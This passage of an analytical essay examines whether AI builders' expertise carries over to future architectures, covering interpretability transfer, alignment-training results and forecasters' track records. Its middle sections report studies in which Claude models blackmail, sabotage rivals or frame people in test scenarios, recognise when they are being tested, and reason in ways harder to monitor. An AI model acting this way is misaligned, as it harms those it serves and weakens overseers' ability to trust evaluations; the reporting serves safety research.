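| Pythia with another Pythia trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Two sets of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Most of the gap from a perfect match therefore comes from the measuring tool. Using a new random start lowers the average by a further 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02.

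This is encouraging, but the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, such as a prefix or a digit. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when their themes agreed. Features for deception or a hidden goal would be complex, so the average probably overstates how much safety-relevant knowledge would carry over.

Wang and colleagues also compared how the two networks continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", a model can predict "Curie" by looking back. In a transformer, one attention head links each token to the one before it, and another uses that link to find the earlier match. To find the equivalent in Mamba, the team replaced internal values with ones from an altered text and observed how the prediction changed. Mamba used much the same algorithm but stored the pair one token later,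 at the token after "Curie". A researcher who knew the transformer's version would have known what to look for but would have looked one token too early. The team does not know why Mamba has this delay.

Both studies used small models without attention layers. Hybrids such as K3 contain both attention and non-attention layers, and information may pass between them in ways that neither study could reveal.

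Interpretability know-how can also go out of date while the architecture stays the same, because research goals and tools change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic over the past year. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes the J++ lens, which reads the concepts in a model's middle layers more reliably than the version Anthropic introduced earlier that year. The J++ lens still uses a single linear map for each layer, so it may carry over better than a detailed diagram of one network's attention heads.

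### How far alignment training generalizes

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to reduce blackmail and similar misbehaviour without merely teaching Claude to pass the tests. Their tests put the model in charge of a task and gave it an unethical way to succeed, such as sabotaging a rival's research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different sets of extra training examples:

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in tests |
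|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no tools and no decision to make. Training on them still matched the best test-like training with about 1/28 as much text, and it did better on a separate, broader audit of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

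The advice method depended on the last step in preparing the data, which would be easy to miss. Claude rewrote every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. Another laboratory could copy the general idea without the rewriting and conclude that advice examples hardly work.

Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the better results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many datasets and found that the obvious one generalized badly. Their work shows that broad generalization is possible, but builders should still expect that untested methods will often generalize poorly.

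The effect of alignment training also depends on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. A builder who reused a trusted alignment dataset on a new base model could therefore get a model with a different character.

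Kutasov and colleagues found something similar with fiction. They suspect that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

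These methods work by changing expectations that come from human writing, so they should carry over fairly well to a new architecture that still learns from text, and poorly to a system like the one Sutton wants, which would not be trained on stories. They should carry over somewhere between fairly well and poorly to a successor that still learns from text but does far more RL. The experiments included only a limited amount of RL aimed at harmlessness, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

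Anthropic has used these techniques on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, which is some direct evidence that they carry over between models. But these models all come from one company, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have not systematically tested larger scale, other architectures or other laboratories' methods. If a successor needed new methods, automated researchers might find them faster than people could, provided there was a reliable test of good behaviour.

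### Readable reasoning and recognizable tests

Builders learn a lot about today's reasoning models by reading the text the models generate before answering. In the blackmail tests, for example, this text often included a justification for the threat. Builders would lose this source of information if a successor reasoned in hidden states instead of text.

Reading a model's written reasoning is already becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, builders will depend more on tools that read internal states. The experiments on Mamba are encouraging because probes worked about as well on this unfamiliar network as on a transformer.

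Test results have become harder to interpret too. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations. The model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, so the score did not show how it would act when it believed the situation was real.

The same doubt applies to the alignment experiments. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. They could still have learned from the extra training that such a temptation is probably a test. This objection applies less to the advice examples than to the test-like ones, because the advice examples contain no trap for the AI to notice. An engineer working on a successor could reuse the precaution of training on one kind of situation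 and testing on another, but would have to find out again which situations the new system recognizes as tests.

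## How well builders have predicted their own field

Some of the forecasts builders have made about AI over the years can now be checked. A good record would be a reason to trust their expectations of successor systems, even if nobody could identify which part of their know-how the forecasts relied on. Forecasts about architecture, scale and general capability are best judged separately, because someone can be right about one and wrong about another.

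### Architecture

Aidan Gomez, who co-authored the 2017 transformer paper and now runs the AI company Cohere, expected a better design to replace the transformer fairly soon. He recalled this in April 2025 on Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Cohere Aidan Gomez on Scaling Limits Emerging*. According to a summary by TubeGraph, in 2018 he would have put the chance of people using transformers seven years later at "pretty close to zero". Leading models in 2025 were still transformers.

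Gomez was recalling his past views, but an earlier interview gives his account some support. In April 2023, he and Biewald discussed state-space models as a possible alternative to the transformer in *Scaling LLMs and Accelerating Adoption with Aidan Gomez at Cohere* (Biewald, 2023). These models, which include S4 and Mamba, keep a fixed-size memory, as linear attention does. Gomez had at first believed they would replace the transformer, and had named a meeting room after them. Researchers then found they could build the models' useful components into a transformer.

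By June 2026 Gomez had changed his mind. He said on the Newcomer Pod episode *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026) that the transformer had absorbed ideas from rival architectures "and we still call it the Transformer". He now thinks it may remain the platform for a very long time, while researchers work on what they build on top of it, such as reasoning.

His old expectation looks more accurate if we ignore what the architecture is called. About three quarters of the layers in Kimi K3 use a fixed-size memory, much as he had expected. But K3 came out in July 2026, after his seven years were up, and its developers kept much of the rest of the transformer design. The most important point for carry-over is that know-how about transformers stayed useful for much longer than he, one of their inventors, expected. Rush, by contrast, expected to lose when he bet against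 the transformer in the wager with Frankle.

The transformer's inventors still disagree about its future. Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones, two of Gomez's co-authors, debated it publicly in May 2026, with Kaiser defending the transformer. Even Kaiser is unsure whether transformers can generalize as people do, according to the notes to an interview with him on Unsupervised Learning. Kaiser and Jones know the design as well as anyone, so more expertise in transformers probably won't settle the question.

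### Scale

In the April 2025 interview, Gomez also said that the idea that scale is all you need was "breaking", because extra money and computation were bringing diminishing returns. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years.

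Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, was more confident in existing methods. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argued that reasoning models still had many easy improvements left in computation, data and algorithms. He pointed out that even an obvious step, such as letting a reasoning model use tools, could take months to implement.

McGrew's expectation of rapid progress in reasoning has held up well, but his larger claim about AGI is still open. Gomez's remark about diminishing returns fits poorly with OpenAI's pretraining loss, which fell about seven times as fast in early 2026 as it had before. But better methods may explain much of that fall, so Gomez could still be right that scale alone brings diminishing returns. Sutskever's forecast fits Kaplan's judgement that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.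 But companies can scale up and do new research at the same time, so it is hard to say what would have proved Sutskever wrong.

### General capability

Tworek made one of the boldest forecasts: in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). The reinforcement learning he was counting on kept raising test scores. But researchers choose training tasks for the abilities they want and then test the model on similar tasks, so scores can rise while users' vaguer problems remain hard. Tworek knew the training method as well as anyone, but he misjudged what the scores showed.

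How far off Tworek's prediction was depends on the definition of AGI. When Newcomer asked in June 2026 whether AGI had arrived, Gomez replied, "in many respects, yes". Tworek was perhaps a year early by that standard, but AGI had still not arrived by his own when he gave the January 2026 interview summarised in Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026).

Builders have also failed to foresee how people would use their work. Gomez says nobody who worked on the transformer paper had any idea what was coming, because they had designed the model for translation. Tworek says he never heard of anyone inside OpenAI who predicted ChatGPT's popularity. That popularity depended partly on how the public would react, which experience of training models does little to help predict.

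OpenAI's expensive bet that reasoning models would prove useful turned out better. Tworek recalls that the company committed to them before there was a market. The first one, o1, was good at puzzles but not very practical, and customers found reasoning models really useful only when o3 could use tools. Tworek was describing his own project, though, so his account may be biased.

Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, has given dates for two of the company's goals, which Chiang reports in *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*: a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, but whether anyone reached that level depends on what an intern has to do. If an intern only has to improve a method repeatedly while a program scores each attempt, Anthropic's agents could already do that.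 An intern may also have to recognise promising projects, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance at that in the TASTE experiment. Because the dates are targets, OpenAI can devote more people and chips to meeting them, which an ordinary forecaster cannot do.

Other forecasts are still open. Karpathy, who also used to work at OpenAI, gave one of the more cautious ones in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). Tworek added two in January 2026, for moments in robotics and biology comparable to the release of ChatGPT:

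| Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Fully automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| Tworek | Breakthrough in robotics | 2028 or 2029 |
| Tworek | AGI | By 2029 |
| Tworek | Breakthrough in biology | 2029 or 2030 |
| Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 |

Karpathy and Tworek differ by about six years on AGI, though some of the gap may come from what each means by it.

### Forecasting tournaments

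Tournaments produce a clearer record because the organisers fix the questions in advance and the participants give probabilities. The largest relevant one ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, and others were experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

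| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same advances in language models probably contributed to all four results, so together they favour the experts by a ratio much closer to that for a single question than to the product of all four. That product, about 65 to 1, would apply only if the results were independent.

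Most of the experts were not frontier builders. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes them as typically working in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. Builders might have done better, if only because they see results from their companies' unreleased models. Those results would help them predict benchmark scores a year or two ahead, but not a kind of system that nobody has built.

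Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such algorithms predict well, so this doesn't show that extending the trend would have been more accurate than the experts on AI. The institute also found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks. A good record of predicting next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about whose long-term views to trust.

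Specialists may learn from their mistakes faster than other people. In an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, meaning their probabilities were closer to how often the predicted events happened, while superforecasters were still too cautious.

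On another question, the experts expected slower progress than the superforecasters did. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict real events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The experts included AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several models were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. No model had clearly beaten them, but the experts' median forecast of 2030 now looks too late.

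### The AAAI survey

Other AI researchers have doubted whether today's methods will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025, and 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). The headline of The Decoder's article, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

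About 67 per cent of the survey's respondents gave a university or similar institution as their main affiliation, and 19 per cent, or roughly 90 people, worked in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and the corporate researchers may not have trained a frontier model. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about (only 31 per cent chose robots and other embodied AI), so the 76 per cent figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people's answers.

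The wording also lets people with very different views agree. Someone who thinks AGI needs just one more idea, such as continual learning, could give the same answer as someone who thinks the whole approach is a dead end. Tworek would presumably now agree with the majority, yet he expects AGI by 2029. The statement gives no date, and builders keep changing their methods as well as scaling them up, so a leading company could build AGI soon without proving the majority wrong.

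In the survey, 61.8 per cent of those who answered the question on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic. Reasoning models have since improved greatly while remaining neural networks. This counts against the estimate, though researchers still disagree about what human-level reasoning is.

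### Why the record is hard to score

Few builders attach probabilities to their public forecasts. With a probability, anyone can calculate a Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose we count AGI as not having arrived in 2025. If Tworek's "might" meant 30 per cent, he scores 0.09, better than the 0.25 he would get for saying 50 per cent. If it meant 90 per cent, he scores 0.81, which is very bad. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was precise enough to check, but such forecasts cover only single training runs.

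Selective recollection also distorts the record. Gomez's story about 2018 is worth telling because the transformer's survival surprised him. A colleague who had expected it to last would have less reason to mention it in an interview, so the stories people repeat may make builders look worse at prediction than they were. Founders who describe their successful bets create the opposite bias.

Commercial interests affect what builders say in public. Gomez told Newcomer that competing to spend the most on frontier models is "a losing race" and that Cohere stays out of it, so diminishing returns would suit his company. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and would benefit if new research mattered more than scale. Stellar Moments valued Tworek's January interview because he had nothing to sell, but by August he was raising money for his new company. These interests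 don't make their forecasts wrong, and Tworek's case is fairly reassuring because he explained publicly what he thought was missing before he sought that money.

Even a correct forecast may show little insight if anyone could have made it by extending a graph. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asks why they should be able to foresee progress at all, given that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Part of its answer is that long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and that AI experts could use similar trends. Outsiders can use these trends too, so a builder who had predicted the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss before 2026 would have given much better evidence of special knowledge than one who predicted another year of steady improvement.

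Combining many forecasts usually helps. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts. But Tworek warns that a hundred researchers who think the same thing are essentially one researcher. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has

error variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

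If the correlation between builders' forecasting errors were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, averaging a hundred builders' forecasts would still leave about 80 per cent of the error variance of a single builder's forecast. Averaging two equally good forecasters whose errors were unrelated would leave only 50 per cent. If people at the leading laboratories think as much alike as Tworek suggests, adding one well-informed outsider could improve a forecast more than adding dozens of builders.

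## When to defer to builders about successors

To defer is to adopt another person's judgement because of who holds it, instead of reasoning through the question oneself. A minister who has never trained a model has to do some of this, because nobody can check every claim about AI personally. The minister still has to judge whom to defer to. *why should i have opinions about ai timelines* points out that deferring to the leaders of AI laboratories gives weight to inside information, while deferring to superforecasters gives weight to a record of accuracy.

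### How a novice can judge experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts without becoming an expert. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records.

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use, because a novice usually can't tell whether a technical premise is true or how strongly it supports the conclusion. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as weak evidence that the first expert knows more, since a skilled debater can give the same impression.

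Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about which experts to trust. Predicting an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130 takes expertise today, but anyone there on the day will be able to check the prediction. Similarly, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss took expertise to make but could be checked once the model was trained. Builders' predictions about successor systems can't be checked yet, and their record on earlier systems is thin and mixed.

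Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites research finding that 38 per cent of studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap doesn't prove dishonesty, since companies may sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to work. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because colleagues will confirm one another's opinions.

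*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether novices can reliably choose between conflicting experts. That doubt is reasonable for a narrow technical dispute, such as whether linear attention harms multi-hop reasoning. But novices can more easily judge which questions an expert has had a chance to learn about.

### When experience produces good judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how professional intuition goes wrong, compared evidence with Gary Klein, who had spent much of his showing that it works, and they found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and practice in that environment with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it. Stock pickers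 have no comparable cues, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help.

Much of a builder's daily work meets both conditions. An engineer may see dozens of loss spikes in one training run and find out within hours whether a fix worked. An engineer who predicts how AI will behave in ten years gets no such feedback.

Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Success at one task can make people overconfident about the other, and neither they nor their audience can easily tell where their skill ends. Confidence is a poor guide because people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is bad.

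Experienced people can also go wrong when a familiar task changes in a way they cannot see. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters could not have learned from thousands of ordinary fires when that building would fall. This argument is about intuition, but builders can also calculate, as when they work out the learning rate for a wider network.

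### Doing the work and talking about it

In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise can advance a field, while those with interactional expertise can discuss it well with contributors but can't do the work themselves. Collins gained interactional expertise by spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He later passed as one of them in a question-and-answer test, although the rules barred mathematical questions.

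*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) quotes part of an argument from 2000 about carry-over. Barry Barish directed LIGO, a project to build 4-kilometre detectors using experience from a 40-metre prototype. He argued that the prototype had already reduced noise to about the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity.

Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which puts more light into the instrument. It had not, but the big detectors would need it. Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, but called this "technical noise", meaning that it would take hard work to overcome but was not a fundamental obstacle. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015 after a major upgrade, which justified Barish's confidence. Even so, Collins, who could not have built a detector, had found a condition that held for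 the prototype but would not hold for its successor.

Collins's objections came from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. When Collins later tried to settle a question about data analysis using his own knowledge of physics, he got into another heated argument, and he and Evans now call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. Well-informed outsiders may therefore be better at asking whether builders' knowledge will carry over than at answering technical questions in the builders' place, especially if dissenting insiders will talk to them.

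### A rule for deference

A simple rule brings these ideas together. Take a yes-or-no question about a successor, and let

- p be the chance that the successor keeps the regularity on which builders rely,
- a be the builders' accuracy if it does,
- b be their accuracy if it does not, and
- c be the accuracy of the best alternative, such as a panel of outsiders or a simple trend.

Defer to the builders if

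pa + (1 − p)b > c

As long as a is greater than b, this is the same as

p > (c − b) / (a − b)

Suppose builders are right 80 per cent of the time if the regularity holds and 50 per cent if it fails, while the best alternative is right 60 per cent of the time. Deferring to builders is then the better choice if p, the probability that the regularity holds, exceeds 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

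Small changes in these values can shift the threshold for p considerably. If builders are actively misled when the regularity fails, as Kasper's engineers were, b might be 0.3, and p would have to exceed 0.6. If instead the alternative improves from 0.6 to 0.7 and everything else keeps its original value, p must exceed two thirds.

A successor has no single p, because each question relies on a different regularity. If a company replaces most of a model's attention layers, p may be high for questions about optimizers and low for questions about caching software. Builders have the best evidence for p because they know the most about the design, but Kasper would have put its own p close to 1. A listener should therefore get the estimate partly from people like Collins and Spero.

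The rule also makes deference all or nothing. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account of when people should rely on AI systems, and the same approach works for human experts, whose opinion is added to the other evidence rather than replacing it. With the numbers above and p at 0.5, builders would be right 65 per cent of the time. If the outsiders' errors are independent of the builders' and the listener starts with no view, then when both groups say yes, there is a 74 per cent chance that they are right. When they disagree, the builders are still more likely to be right, but the chance is only 55 per cent. A minister who simply deferred to the builders would miss this drop in certainty.

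### The case for deferring broadly

Those who would defer to builders on most questions point first to the evidence that builders see, such as unpublished failed runs and unreleased models. Builders will probably also build the successor, so they will learn about it first. Collins and Evans describe a related advantage, "referred expertise", in managers of scientific projects. Someone who has contributed to one science understands what contributing to a neighbouring one involves, even without knowing its details. An engineer who has scaled up transformers could bring similar understanding to a very different network.

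The strongest argument for deferring to builders is that outsiders' theories go out of date too. The rule treats c, outsiders' accuracy, as fixed, but a change that makes builders' knowledge unreliable may do the same to everyone else's. Suppose outsiders are right 65 per cent of the time if the regularity holds and 50 per cent if it fails, while builders are right 80 and 50 per cent of the time. Builders are then never less accurate than outsiders, so a listener should defer to them however small p, the probability that the regularity holds, is. Many outside expectations about AI now look wrong, including the view that human-level reasoning would need mostly symbolic techniques.

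The best reply is that some alternatives don't depend on the same regularity. A specialist in drug trials knows things about regulators that will stay true whatever network designs the drugs. People can also misread evidence they have direct access to, as Kasper's team did with Canon's machine. When builders are confidently wrong, b can fall well below what a cautious outsider would achieve.

### The case for deferring little

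The opposing view is that skill with current systems carries over little to different ones. Byrnes holds a strong form of this view, since he expects a new learning algorithm to make today's scaling curves irrelevant. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further and doubts expert opinion in general. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same cognitive biases.

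Builders may also lack knowledge in areas close to their own. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 63 per cent of AI experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Fifty-eight per cent were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check. The survey compares AI developers to software developers, who are not necessarily cybersecurity experts.

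Builders' commercial stakes may also bias their forecasts. A forecast of rapid progress may attract money, and a forecast of safe behaviour may keep regulators away, so listeners can't correct for the bias by always adjusting in one direction. If self-interest lowered both a and b by 0.05 in the worked case, the threshold for p would rise from one third to one half. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, use one company's claim about its agents to argue for independent evaluation.

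Mizrahi's argument is too broad, because Kahneman and Klein show that some experts do far better than novices where cues are reliable and feedback is quick. The survey is weak evidence about frontier builders, and an engineer may have dealt with a problem for years without knowing its name in the safety literature. A builder's stake in the answer also matters less when a mistake would be expensive for the builder. Outsiders learned more about OpenAI's real expectations from its early spending on reasoning models than they would have from an interview. Someone who refuses to defer to builders still has to get an answer elsewhere, and that answer may be less accurate.

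### Deferring by question

If expertise is fractionated, it makes more sense to defer to builders on near-term engineering, where they get constant feedback, than on how a system will behave years from now or what it will do to society. The bitter lesson suggests a similar division, since it casts much more doubt on the domain knowledge builders code by hand than on their knowledge of general methods.

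Builders' experience helps least in predicting AI's social effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI's effects arrive. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They complain that many AI chief executives ignore such bottlenecks when they predict a century of progress in a few years.

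A builder could answer that sufficiently capable AI would remove the bottlenecks too, perhaps by simulating some trials or running the companies that conduct them. Kapoor and colleagues also want to know whether simulation could replace part of a trial. The effect on society would then depend partly on AI's capabilities, which builders do know more about. A listener can ask each group about the part it knows best. For example, builders might give an 80 per cent chance that AI will design good drug candidates by a certain date, and trial specialists might give a 25 per cent chance that approvals will then speed up greatly. The chance of both is 20 per cent, though someone who asked only the builders might have assumed it was 80 per cent.

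People outside science may have some of the best knowledge for answering the second half of such a question. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from local sheep farmers. Collins and Evans argue that the scientists should have learned from the farmers, who had contributory expertise about their sheep and land that was in some respects greater than the scientists' own. Nurses and court clerks may have similar expertise about what will slow AI down in a hospital or a court.

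People who defer to builders on some questions but not others can choose the questions to suit themselves. For example, they can trust builders who promise a cure but call the same people unqualified when they warn of job losses. One safeguard is to decide whose judgement will count before hearing what they think.

### Disagreement, private information and selection

Builders often disagree, as MiniMax and Moonshot AI did about linear attention. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a listener who believed one at random would be right half the time, which is worse than the 60 per cent alternative in the worked case.

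Counting heads doesn't always help either. Goldman shows why with a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours a hypothesis H. If experts X and Y both believe H, the ratio is

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

If Y copies X, Y is equally likely to agree with X whether H is true or false. The second bracket therefore equals 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. This holds even if Y copies X only some of the time, provided that the truth of H doesn't affect when Y copies.

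Private information makes it harder to decide when to defer to builders, because outside panels often lack it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, only nine of the 227 participants who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company. Outsiders can't weigh evidence they aren't allowed to see, and builders can easily claim that anyone who saw it would agree with them. Builders can address this by publishing a dated prediction that anyone can check later, or by showing the evidence to an independent evaluator. If they do neither, a listener has little reason to give secret evidence much weight on a question about a distant successor.

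People who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to work on it. In a hypothetical example, a hundred equally able researchers are evenly divided over whether a method will work. If 80 per cent of the believers and 20 per cent of the doubters join a laboratory that uses it, the laboratory will have 40 believers and 10 doubters. A survey of its staff would find that 80 per cent expect the method to work, though only half of the hundred researchers do.

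AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tried to put a limit on this effect using older surveys. AGI researchers expected AGI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers, who expected it several decades sooner than people outside the field. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a probable maximum for the bias, because greater knowledge could also explain them. Progress since then has surprised many outsiders more than insiders, so knowledge probably explains a good part of the gaps. A listener can reduce the remaining bias by also asking people who have left the laboratories or changed their minds while working there.

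### Three sample questions

The table applies the rule to three questions. All the numbers are rough guesses, chosen to show how the reasoning works.

| Question | p | a | b | c | Builders' expected accuracy | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model with Kimi K3's design train stably at twice the size? | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Will a system that learns separately from each user still follow its safety training after a year? | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.49 | No |
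| Will AI halve the time it takes to develop and approve a new drug within ten years? | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | No |

On the first question, builders have practised on closely related systems and would soon find out if they were wrong. Even someone much more sceptical about carry-over should defer to them, because deferring is the better choice unless p falls below 0.29.

The answer to the second question depends much more on p. Builders' tests assume fixed weights, and b is below one half because good results before release could make builders too confident. But if all users shared one model and the company tested every update, as Cursor does, p might be 0.7. The builders' expected accuracy would then rise to 0.61, enough to justify deferring to them. The minister should therefore ask how the system will learn before deciding whom to believe about its behaviour.

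The value of p hardly matters for the third question. Even if everything builders know about AI carried over, their accuracy would be 0.55, below that of people who understand trials and regulators. The minister should still ask builders what the system will be able to do, then take their answer to the trial specialists.
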